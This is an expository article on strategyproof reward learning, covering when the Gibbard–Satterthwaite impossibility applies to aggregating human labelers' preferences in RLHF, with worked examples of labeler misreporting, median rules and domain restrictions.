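# Strategyproof reward learning under restricted preferences: when the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies

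## The theorem, and how learning a reward resembles a vote

Strategyproof reward learning is the design of methods that train an AI system on several people's preferences without giving anyone a reason to lie about theirs. It draws on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of adjusting a language model after its initial training. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a program fits a numerical score called a reward to their choices, and further training steers the model towards answers that score highly. Strategyproof reward learning also draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. That field has a famous negative result about lying, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and much of the work on strategyproof reward learning is finding out when the theorem applies.

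### What the theorem rules out

A voting rule takes a ranking of the possible outcomes from each voter and returns one outcome. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. The preference domain is the set of rankings a voter may hold, and it is unrestricted if a voter may hold any ranking.

Under most familiar rules, a voter can gain by lying in some profiles. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a small example with plurality, where the outcome with the most first places wins. Three voters choose among x, y and z, and ties go to the alphabetically earliest outcome. Voter 1 ranks x first, voter 2 ranks y first, and voter 3 ranks z first and y second. If voter 3 is honest, all three outcomes tie and x, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 pretends to like y best, y wins.

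A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is demanding, but it means an honest voter doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. A rule is onto if every outcome wins in at least one profile. It is unanimous if it picks the shared best outcome whenever all voters have the same preferences. A dictatorship is a rule under which one fixed voter always gets their best outcome.

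By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule that is onto and strategyproof is a dictatorship if there are three or more outcomes and the preference domain is unrestricted. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this for deterministic rules in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974) and published the proof in a journal the following year.

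The theorem no longer forces a dictatorship if any one of its conditions is dropped. With only two outcomes, majority vote is strategyproof. If the rule need not be onto, it can exclude all but two outcomes and use a majority vote between those. Some versions of the theorem assume unanimity instead of onto, but the two conditions are equivalent for strategyproof rules. An onto rule picks each outcome x in some profile, and a strategyproof rule that picks x still picks it after voters move x up to first place. A rule with both properties must therefore pick x when everyone ranks it first.

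The condition on the domain is easy to overlook, but one step of the proof that Demuynck (2026) sets out for students in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* shows how much depends on it. Suppose voter 1 likes x best, voter 2 likes y best, and a strategyproof, unanimous rule picks a compromise z. If y moves up to second place in voter 1's ranking and nothing else changes, the winner must be y or z. If any other outcome won, voter 1 could gain by reporting the new ranking when the old one was true, or the reverse. The winner can't be z, because both voters now rank y above z and such a rule never picks an outcome that everyone ranks below some other one. So y wins. By the same reasoning, x wins if it moves up to second place in voter 2's ranking while voter 1's original ranking stays the same. But if both changes happen together, y should still win because voter 2 still ranks it first, and x should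 still win because voter 1 still ranks it first. They can't both win, so the rule could never have picked z. The remaining steps establish that the voter who gets their way is the same one in every profile.

The argument requires voters who hold the altered ranking. Let x, y and z be tax rates of 10%, 30% and 20%. The altered voter 1 ranks 10% first, 30% second and 20% last. If nobody has preferences like that, the argument fails at its first step and the compromise is still possible.

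For reward learning, the most important way around the theorem is to restrict the domain of preferences, but any guarantee that relies on the restriction fails if the voters' real preferences don't fit it. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer can't make preferences fit by rejecting the ballots that don't, because this just forces the voters who hold those preferences to lie.

Other ways around the theorem have turned out narrower than they look. Gibbard extended it in 1977 to rules that use chance. The only strategyproof ones are lotteries over rules in which only one voter's report counts and rules in which only two outcomes can win. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) reviews attempts to weaken strategyproofness, for instance by requiring honesty to be the best choice only for a voter who thinks of the other voters as independent draws from one population. Even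 then, an efficient rule that treats voters alike has to be a random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and gives that voter their best outcome. The paper gets better rules by also assuming that voters think in coarse probabilities.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reward learning starts from queries. A query is a prompt with two candidate responses, and a labeler, a person whose reported preferences help to determine the reward, picks the one they like better. Suppose there are N labelers and each answers m comparisons. In the standard pipeline, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe, the next step is to assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model a labeler with reward function $r$, given prompt $s$, prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

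$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,b)}}.$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. The program then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

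Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, $r(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a known feature map that turns a prompt and response into $d$ numbers, such as scores for brevity and politeness, and the reward parameter $\theta$ holds the weight that a labeler puts on each. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, with a richer feature map, a linear reward can also represent preferences that are nonlinear in the raw attributes. But if the features leave out something people care about, the paper's guarantees hold only for the linear approximation of those people's preferences.

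A policy gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses, and a language model is one example. Training looks for a policy with high expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Under a linear reward, all that a labeler cares about in a policy $\pi$ is its feature occupancy, the average feature vector that it produces:

$$z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))], \qquad \text{value to labeler } i = \langle \theta_i, z_\pi \rangle.$$

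A policy that gives a response with features (1/2, 1/2) half the time and one with features (3/4, 0) the other half has feature occupancy (5/8, 1/4). Every labeler values two policies with the same occupancy equally, even if the policies produce very different text.

Linearity also shrinks the preference domain. The value of a half-and-half mixture of two policies is the average of their values, so no labeler can rank the mixture strictly above both or strictly below both. The proof of the theorem relied on such a voter, one who ranks the compromise last. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out more generally that linear preferences form a smaller domain than the classical impossibility results assume, and that more strategyproof rules exist on it.

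### Why disagreement makes this a vote

If the labels are noisy measurements of a single true reward, labelers are interchangeable, and more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Halpern and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when people want different things, because fitting one reward then settles a conflict between them.

Suppose 100 labelers each compare the same two responses, A and B. In one population, everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. In another, 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B. The pooled labels look the same, so the fitted reward gap is about 0.41 in both cases, although it describes everyone in the first population and no one in the second. The designer cannot learn from more labels what would be fair to the 40 who prefer B. Training can then greatly widen the gap. If the drift penalty has a weight of one tenth, the best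 policy multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by about 58.

Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Many developers first replace the labels on each query with the majority verdict. This step changes the voting rule, though it looks like noise removal. The new rule is Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

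There is also experimental evidence that how replies are assigned to labelers can change the learned model, even when nobody lies. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, took recorded judgments of whether an AI system's replies were safe and changed only who judged which reply. In their first split of the data, 104 people each judged three replies and each reply had three judges, with fixed gender quotas. The model flagged 15.64% of new items as unsafe when the assignment ignored people's past judgments, and 72.37% when it sent replies to people whose past judgments suggested they would object. If labelers were interchangeable, reassigning them would add little but noise. Noise is unlikely to explain this increase, because models from six other assignments that ignored past judgments disagreed with one another on only about 5% of decisions in that split. The effect was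 much smaller in a second split of the same data, where the flag rate rose from 0% to 5.02%.

### A profitable lie

People who know that their labels decide a conflict may choose them to influence the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated people among the labelers to worry about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a strategic labeler can gain. In its model, a labeler lies by answering every comparison as a person with some other reward parameter would. A method is strategyproof if no such lie raises the labeler's expected value, whatever data the other labelers supply.

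They first examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method for learning from labelers who disagree. With enough data, it picks the policy with the highest sum of the labelers' reported values. Suppose two labelers have true parameters $\theta_1 = (1,0)$ and $\theta_2 = (0,1)$, so each cares about one feature and is indifferent to the other. Action a has features (1/2, 1/2), and action b has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 considers reporting (1, −1), which means claiming to dislike the feature that labeler 2 values.

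| Reports | Action | Labeler 1's reported value | Labeler 2's reported value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both honest | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1 reports (1, −1) | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Labeler 1 reports (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the method picks a, and labeler 1 gets 1/2. After the lie, it picks b, and labeler 1's true value rises to 3/4. Labeler 2's value drops from 1/2 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

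Labeler 1 really does prefer b, and the lie only exaggerates by how much. This would be hard to spot in the comparison data, where an honest labeler 1 picks b over a about 56% of the time and a lying one about 68%. The problem comes from adding up preference intensities that nobody can check. The theorem doesn't explain it, because with two actions a majority vote on the rankings would have been strategyproof.

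A labeler can still gain by misreporting when the method protects the worst-off labeler. MaxMin-RLHF, the second method that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine, picks the policy whose lowest reported value is highest. With the same actions and the same labeler 1, but with labeler 2's parameter set to (1/2, 1/2), honest reports give a minimum of 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so a wins. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), the minimum for a falls to 0 while b stays at 3/8, so b wins and labeler 1 again gets 3/4.

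The loss can be far more than a quarter of the total. In another example, N − 1 labelers all want the same response and care only about the first feature, while the remaining labeler cares only about the second. Nobody cares about the third. With the bounds on parameters and features set to 1, the response that the majority wants has features of roughly (0.9999, 0, 0), and the alternative has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). The lone labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with full weight. The reported sum for the alternative is then 0.99995, just enough to win under Pessimistic Social Welfare, and the true total drops from 0.9999 to 0.01. Making the 0.01 smaller brings the true total even closer to zero.

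This is a worst case, constructed so that the others' weights add up to only the maximum that one person may report. With three or more labelers, the lie would have failed if each of the others had used the full permitted weight.

The examples also leave out the most common method, ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels and fits one reward to them regardless of who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in a limiting case, where labelers always choose the response they truly prefer and the training queries have the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Each label is then one vote for one side, and labelers can't show how strong their preferences are. When choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, labelers can signal that strength by how consistently they choose, and the result holds only approximately. So whether people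 can gain by lying depends on the rule and on what it lets labelers express.

### The order of a designer's decisions

Someone designing such a rule first has to identify the outcome labelers care about. This might be the reward weights themselves, the policy trained on them, the answer to each query or the scores of particular responses, and the theorem can apply to one of these and not to another. The designer then has to establish which preferences labelers may hold over that outcome before choosing a rule, because those preferences determine which rules can be strategyproof.

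A rule that is exactly strategyproof when labelers hand over their true weights can stop being strategyproof when a program has to estimate those weights from m noisy comparisons per labeler. Strategyproofness can also reduce welfare, the average value that labelers get from the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/N of the best possible welfare with N labelers, so a designer with a thousand labelers has good reason to ask which assumptions would raise that fraction.

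## Deciding what is chosen and whether the impossibility applies

Labelers may care about the reward function itself, the ranking of responses it implies, or the policy trained on it. Members of a panel that decides how much a model should value brevity may care about the reward function's weights. The ranking matters if an application samples several responses and shows users the highest-scoring one. People who only read the model's replies care about the policy.

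Whether honesty is a labeler's best strategy under a given rule can depend on which of these concerns the labeler has. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with features A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.6), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, 0). Three labelers each report a weight for each feature, and the rule takes the median report for each feature. Labeler 1's true weights are (1, 0.5), which make A, B, C and D worth 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The other two labelers both report 0.7 for the first feature, so its median is 0.7 whatever labeler 1 reports. For the second feature they report −1 and 0.9, so labeler 1 can set the median anywhere from −1 to 0.9.

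| Labeler 1's report on the second feature | Learned weights | Ranking | Pairs in a different order from labeler 1's | Policy's value to labeler 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | (0.7, 0.5) | B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | (0.7, 0.1) | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.988 |
| −1 | (0.7, −1) | A, D, B, C | 2 | 0.999 |

The last column assumes that the original model gives each response equally often and that the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1.

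A labeler who wants the learned weights to match their own, feature by feature, should report honestly, because the second weight then comes out at exactly 0.5. A labeler who cares about the ranking does better by reporting 0.1. A labeler who cares about the policy should choose −1 from the three reports, because it lowers B's score so much that the trained model almost always gives A, even though it makes the ranking worse. Whether this rule is strategyproof depends on whether the designer counts the weights, the ranking or the policy as the outcome.

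### Continuous outputs

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is usually stated for a choice from a finite list, while a reward weight can take any value in a range. This difference alone doesn't remove the impossibility. Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, proved that if labelers may hold any continuous preference, they can manipulate every nondictatorial rule with more than two possible outcomes. A preference is continuous if, whenever x is better than y, every outcome close enough to x is better than every outcome close enough to y.

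With finitely many outcomes, Barberà and Peleg's result coincides with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With a continuum of outcomes, neither result implies the other. Requiring continuity then excludes discontinuous rankings, so a theorem about all rankings leaves open whether the impossibility still holds for labelers with continuous preferences. Barberà and Peleg proved that it does, using a new proof.

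Taking the median can reward lying when a preference has more than one peak. Suppose three labelers set one weight between 0 and 1. One wants 0.5 and another wants 0.9. The third likes 0.2 best and 0.9 almost as much, and dislikes values around 0.5. This preference is continuous but has two peaks. If the third labeler is honest, the median is 0.5. Claiming to want 0.9 moves the median to 0.9, which they much prefer. Lying would not have helped if their preference had been single-peaked, with one best point and outcomes getting no better further away from it.

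Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that in two or more dimensions, a strategyproof rule must still be dictatorial if labelers may hold any continuous, convex preference. Convexity means that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than both of them. Linear preferences are only a small subset of continuous, convex preferences, so Zhou's result doesn't settle whether linear rewards avoid dictatorship.

### Labelers who care about the whole ranking

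When the output is a ranking, the designer needs to know how labelers compare rankings. A labeler's own ranking of the responses doesn't fully determine this. Someone who ranks the responses A, B, C presumably likes that order best as an output, but their second choice could be either B, A, C or A, C, B.

In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, Bossert and Sprumont (2014) assume very little about which resulting rankings a labeler prefers. One ranking is between two others if it agrees with them on every pair that they order the same way. They call a rule strategyproof if no misreport can change the result to a different ranking that is between the honest result and the labeler's own ranking. Suppose a labeler ranks A, B, C and honesty produces B, C, A. Both rankings put B above C. If a misreport produces B, A, C, the result still has B above C and now also has A above C, as the labeler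 does, so the rule is not strategyproof.

They study three classes of rules that pass. The first starts from the majority preference on each pair and alters it monotonically. The second starts from a fixed ranking, the status quo, and improves on it. The third generalizes the Condorcet–Kemeny method, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, counting one disagreement for each pair that a voter orders differently.

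The test is weak because it ignores many lies that a labeler would probably want to tell. In the example, it allows a lie that produces A, C, B, because that ranking puts C above B and so isn't between the labeler's ranking and the honest result. Yet A, C, B differs from the labeler's ranking on only one pair, while the honest result differs on two. In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) use a stronger test. They assume that labelers want the output to differ from their own ranking on as few pairs as possible, a count known as the Kemeny distance, and call a rule strategyproof only if no lie reduces it. Athanasoglou had shown in 2016 that all the rules Bossert and Sprumont identified can fail this stronger test.

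Some rules pass it, but they are much less appealing. Athanasoglou and colleagues show that, in many cases with more than two alternatives, no such rule can treat all people alike and all alternatives alike. If the rule must treat alternatives alike, they offer "semi-dictator" rules, which give one person outsize influence and let committees of the others limit it. If it must treat people alike, they find rules for three alternatives, some of them special cases of Bossert and Sprumont's. A computer search found one more rule for two people and four alternatives. This work doesn't provide a ready-made rule for a designer with dozens of responses and hundreds of labelers.

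Assuming that labelers judge a ranking by how many pairs it gets wrong is itself a domain restriction, and avoiding dictatorship depends heavily on it. If labelers may instead hold any preferences over rankings that respect betweenness, then any rule that treats alternatives alike and never lets a labeler gain by lying is a dictatorship. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bonkoungou for this.

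They also report an objection to the count, adapted from Nishimura and Ok. A professor ranks three job candidates in the order A, B, C, and the department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who is available. The orders B, A, C and A, C, B each get one pair wrong. But A, C, B leads to a better hire than B, A, C if all three candidates are available or only A and B are, and a worse one only if the choice is between B and C. An application that samples a few responses and shows the best-scoring one works the same way, so its designer would do better to treat the response chosen from each sample as the outcome than to count pairs.

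### One feature for each response

Linearity limits how labelers can rank mixtures of policies, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies if a method has to pick a single response and there are enough features. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove their 1/N bound on welfare, by showing that any method with a better guarantee could be turned into a voting rule that the theorem forbids.

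Take one prompt with K possible responses, where K is at least four. Give each response a feature of its own, so that the first has features (1, 0, …, 0), the second (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. A labeler's reward for a response is then just the matching entry of $\theta$, and a linear reward can express any ranking. For each ranking, the proof fixes one $\theta$ that gives

$$1 \text{ to the first choice}, \quad 1-\delta \text{ to the second}, \quad \delta\,(K-j) \text{ to the } j\text{-th, for } j>2,$$

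where $\delta$ is a very small positive number. With four responses and $\delta = 0.01$, the values are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. Each labeler likes two responses a lot and has almost no use for the rest.

Suppose that some strategyproof method always gets within a fixed distance of the best welfare, and that this distance is smaller than (N−1)/N. We can turn the method into a voting rule by giving it the $\theta$ that matches each voter's ranking and taking the response it picks as the winner. This voting rule is strategyproof because the method is.

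This voting rule can produce at least three outcomes. When all voters have the same ranking, the method's guarantee requires it to pick their first or second choice, because any other response would give everyone almost nothing and leave a gap of nearly 1. If only two responses could win and all voters ranked them third and fourth, the method would have to pick one of them, which would violate the guarantee.

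The rule isn't a dictatorship either. If labeler 1 were the dictator, they might rank response 1 first and response 2 second while everyone else ranks response 2 first and response 1 last. The rule would then choose response 1, with a welfare of $1/N$, when response 2 would have given $(N-\delta)/N$. With ten labelers and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 0.1 against 0.999. As $\delta$ shrinks, the gap approaches $(N-1)/N$, so a dictatorship would break the guarantee. The voting rule is thus strategyproof, has at least three possible outcomes and isn't a dictatorship. The theorem rules out this combination, so no such method exists.

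Without further restrictions on preferences, any strategyproof method therefore has a worst-case loss of at least (N−1)/N when values run from 0 to 1, and it can't guarantee more than 1/N of the best welfare. If no response has a negative value to anyone, picking a labeler at random and giving them their favorite response guarantees that fraction. Each labeler has a 1/N chance of being picked and getting a response at least as good for them as the one that is best for the group.

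Tolerating small gains from lying can avoid the impossibility, but only if the tolerated gain is not too small. Leung and colleagues report that Birrell and Pass found good voting rules for N voters under which no voter can gain more than order 1/N by lying. If the tolerated gain shrinks faster than 1/N², something close to the original impossibility holds. This matters for reward learning because a method that estimates weights from noisy comparisons will rarely be exactly strategyproof.

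A designer could also make payments part of the outcome, which replaces a restriction on preferences over responses with one on preferences over money. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their report causes the others. It is strategyproof if each person's utility is the value they place on the outcome minus what they pay. But suppose that, for even one possible kind of person, the extra amount they would pay to get x instead of y depends on how much y costs them. A tight budget could cause this. In that case, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) show in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* that every deterministic mechanism that is strategyproof, never pays participants and has the other usual good properties lets one person choose the outcome from a fixed price list.

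### Policies that mix responses

A language model usually chooses its responses at random, so the outcome is a lottery over responses. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) studies random rules that use only rankings. It calls such a rule strategyproof if honesty gives a labeler at least as high an expected value as any lie, for every set of values that fits the labeler's ranking. If labelers may hold any ranking of three or more outcomes, and every outcome is certain to win under some combination of rankings, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which may give some labelers a higher chance of being drawn than others.

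Brandt and colleagues count this as a negative result because random dictatorships can't select compromise options. If a hundred labelers each have a different favorite but share a second choice they like almost as much, a random dictatorship never picks that second choice.

Reward learning uses more than rankings, and the extra information affects how people compare lotteries. Two labelers who both rank the responses A, B, C may disagree about whether a guaranteed B is better than a coin flip between A and C. A rule might use that disagreement to find better compromises. Gibbard studied such rules in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), but only when each voter has finitely many possible reports. Aanund Hylland removed that limit in an unpublished 1980 paper, proving that if people may assign any values to three or more outcomes, every strategyproof and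 unanimous rule is a random dictatorship.

Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen gave a new proof of Hylland's result in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2007). In their version, people notice a difference in value only if it reaches some minimum size. As that size shrinks to zero, strategyproof and unanimous rules converge to random dictatorships. The result therefore doesn't depend on people having infinitely fine preferences.

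Hylland's theorem applies directly to some linear rewards. Suppose there are three responses whose feature vectors are the corners of a triangle. A linear reward with two weights can give these responses any three values, up to an added constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices, so linearity excludes none of the preferences that the theorem requires a rule to handle. Each point in the triangle is the feature occupancy of exactly one lottery over the three responses. A strategyproof, unanimous rule that may choose any point in the triangle must therefore be a random dictatorship.

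Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their 1/N bound to methods that produce random policies, but this argument is less secure. In their proof, each labeler has a different favorite, and all share a second choice drawn from a large pool. A dictatorship never picks the shared response, and a rule that chooses between two fixed responses rarely does, because the pool is large. However, Gibbard's theorem for random rules also allows rules that depend on one labeler's report without being dictatorships, and the proof doesn't cover these. For example, a rule could pick one labeler's first choice half the time and their second choice the other half. Honesty is optimal under this rule, yet the rule would pick the shared response half the time. If the shared response were moved to third place, this rule would never pick it. Hylland's theorem excludes all rules of this kind if the method has to be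 unanimous.

For random policies, the bound holds only if there are many responses as well as many labelers. A policy that ignores every report and picks one of K responses with equal probability is strategyproof, and it achieves at least 1/K of the best welfare if no values are negative. With four responses and a thousand labelers, that is at least a quarter of the best welfare, whereas the bound for deterministic methods is a thousandth. Few designers would want such a policy, though, because it isn't unanimous.

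### Counting the rankings

A designer can measure how much linearity restricts the domain by counting the rankings that linear rewards can produce. Thomas Cover solved this counting problem in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (1967).

With two features, as $\theta$ turns through a full circle, two responses swap places whenever $\theta$ passes a direction in which they score equally. This happens twice per turn for each pair. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there are 90 swaps and 90 rankings, out of 3,628,800 conceivable ones. This count assumes that no two of the lines joining pairs of responses are parallel or coincide. Otherwise, there are fewer rankings.

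For more features, write $Q(K,d)$ for the number of rankings of K responses in general position with $d$ features. Cover's formula builds it up one response at a time:

$$Q(K+1,d) = Q(K,d) + K\,Q(K,d-1),$$

starting from two rankings whenever there is only one feature or there are only two responses. For ten responses it gives the following.

| Features | Possible rankings | Share of all rankings |
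|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 100% |

K responses in general position allow every ranking when there are at least K − 1 features. For example, three responses at the corners of a triangle allow all six rankings with only two features. Reward models built on language models commonly score a response from thousands of internal features, so linearity alone is unlikely to exclude any ranking of a few dozen responses. If every ranking is possible and the rule must pick one response, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

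Knowing something about the weights can reduce the number of possible rankings even when linearity alone doesn't. Responses A, B and C from the first example form a triangle, so unrestricted weights produce all six rankings. But if the designer knows that every labeler likes both features, both weights must be positive. B scores 0.6 on each feature, so its value is then always higher than that of at least one of A and C. Nobody can rank B last, which leaves four rankings: A, B, C; B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A. These are the single-peaked rankings with B in the middle, and for them the median is strategyproof. This result depends on both weights being positive, so it could fail if a labeler dislikes one of the features.

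The designer has to count the possible rankings of all the responses that the rule can choose, because a larger set of responses may allow a better rule. Consider the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any three form a triangle, so linear rewards can produce all six rankings of them, and a strategyproof, unanimous rule restricted to those three is a dictatorship. With all four available, linear rewards produce only 8 of the 24 rankings, leaving ties aside. An odd number of labelers can then take a separate majority vote on the sign of each feature, and nobody gains by lying.

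The test also assumes that labelers' preferences can occur in any combination. Brandt and colleagues study a restriction that permits every individual ranking but excludes profiles without a Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. With an odd number of voters, picking the Condorcet winner is strategyproof on the remaining profiles. They cite strong evidence that real elections usually have such a winner. But they also show that the restriction can't be relaxed much, since only random dictatorships remain on any larger domain that is sufficiently connected. A designer who relies on this restriction has to be confident that it holds for the whole group of labelers, and can't check it one person at a time.

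### Linked domains

If each labeler's preferences vary independently, the theorem can be avoided only if some rankings are ruled out. However, allowing only a few rankings does not guarantee that the theorem stops applying. Ma and colleagues list several smaller domains on which other researchers have shown that it still holds, including the linked domains that Navin Aswal, Shurojit Chatterji and Arunava Sen introduced in *Dictatorial Domains* (2003).

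Two responses are linked if some permitted ranking puts one first and the other second, and another puts them the other way round. The domain is linked if the designer can list the responses so that the first two are linked to each other and each later one is linked to at least two responses before it. On a linked domain, every strategyproof and unanimous rule is a dictatorship. The proof first shows that one voter controls the choice among the earliest responses on the list, then uses the links to extend that voter's control to each later response.

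With ten responses, a domain of only 34 rankings can be enough to force a dictatorship. The first pair needs one link and each of the other eight responses needs two, which makes 17 links, and each link needs two rankings. By contrast, if the ten responses lie along a line and preferences are single-peaked, there are 512 possible rankings, but the median is strategyproof. A labeler whose favorite is at one end of the line always has the same second choice, so the response at that end has only one link.

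The definition of a linked domain is easy to check for linear rewards with two features when the responses lie around a circle. A labeler's second choice is always next to their first, so each response is linked only to its two neighbors. With four or more responses, these links don't meet the definition, so the linked-domain theorem doesn't settle whether the 90 rankings of ten such responses allow a strategyproof rule that isn't a dictatorship.

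With three features, the linked-domain condition often shows that the impossibility applies. Suppose the responses are the corners of a solid, so that each is the favorite under some weights. Two responses are linked exactly when an edge joins them. If the corners are in general position, every face is a triangle. We can then list the corners of one face and add the others by moving repeatedly to a neighboring face. Each new corner has edges to two corners already on the list, so the domain is linked. A strategyproof, unanimous rule that picks one of the responses is therefore still a dictatorship, even though ten such responses allow only 1,742 rankings, about 0.05% of all possible rankings.

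The impossibility doesn't apply to the corners of a cube because they aren't in general position. The faces are squares, no three corners are all linked to one another, and separate majority votes on the three features are strategyproof. Shifting each corner slightly in a random direction splits every square face into two triangles and makes the domain linked. The majority votes are then no longer exactly strategyproof, although a voter can gain only a little by lying if the shifts are small. Rules that rely on a rectangular set of achievable policies are fragile in the same way, because real features are unlikely to form an exact rectangle.

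## Combining opinions on a single reward weight

The impossibility is easiest to avoid when labelers disagree about only one number. Suppose every labeler's reward has the form

$$r(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{help}(s,a) + \lambda\cdot \text{safety}(s,a).$$

All labelers agree on how helpful and how safe each response is. They differ only in λ, the weight they put on safety, which lies between 0 and 1. The designer has to pick one λ for training.

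Say three labelers want the weight to be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The mean is 0.4, but by reporting 1 the third labeler can raise it to 0.5, which is closer to 0.7. The median is 0.3 whether the third labeler reports 0.7 or 1.

### Why the median is strategyproof

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. A labeler's preferences over λ are single-peaked if the labeler has a best value and, on either side of it, never prefers a value further away to a closer one. A labeler whose best value is 0.3 may prefer 0.6 to 0.2, or the reverse, because they are on opposite sides of 0.3, but can't prefer 0.6 to 0.5.

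The median is strategyproof for an odd number of labelers. Suppose the reports of everyone except labeler i are fixed, and let $a \le b$ be the two middle values among them. If labeler i reports something between $a$ and $b$, that report is the median. A lower report makes the median $a$, and a higher one makes it $b$. So labeler i can get any result from $a$ to $b$ and nothing else. An honest report gives them their best point if it is in that range, and otherwise the end of the range nearer to it. With single-peaked preferences, no other result in the range is better for them.

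In the example, the third labeler can only get a result from 0.2 to 0.3, and an honest report gives 0.3, the best available. Under the mean, they could get anything from about 0.17 to 0.5, but an honest report gives 0.4, which isn't the best they could get. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) explains that any rule is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect faces a menu of results that their own report can't change, and an honest report gets them the best item on it.

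Using the median also means that no group can lie in a way that makes all its members better off, unless they pay one another. To pull the result below 0.3, someone whose best point is 0.3 or higher would have to report less than 0.3, and that person would be worse off. The same reasoning applies to pushing the result above 0.3.

The median also wins every head-to-head majority vote. Labelers 1 and 2 prefer 0.3 to anything higher, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer it to anything lower. The same reasoning holds for any odd number of labelers with single-peaked preferences, so a Condorcet winner always exists and the designer doesn't have to assume one.

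With an even number of labelers, standard software takes the median by averaging the two middle reports, which can reward misreporting. If two labelers want 0.2 and 0.6, the software returns 0.4, but the second labeler can get 0.6 by reporting 1. Always using the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher, prevents this.

### Phantom votes

The median isn't the only strategyproof rule for one number. Hervé Moulin found all the others in 1980, under mild conditions. Suppose labelers may hold any single-peaked preference, and the rule must treat them alike and be efficient, which means that no other outcome would be better for everyone. Then the rule is strategyproof exactly when there are fixed numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{N-1}$ such that

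$$f(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N)=\text{median}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N,\;\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{N-1}).$$

The fixed numbers are called phantom votes, or phantoms. The designer chooses them before seeing any reports. There are 2N − 1 numbers in total, which is always odd, so the median is a single value.

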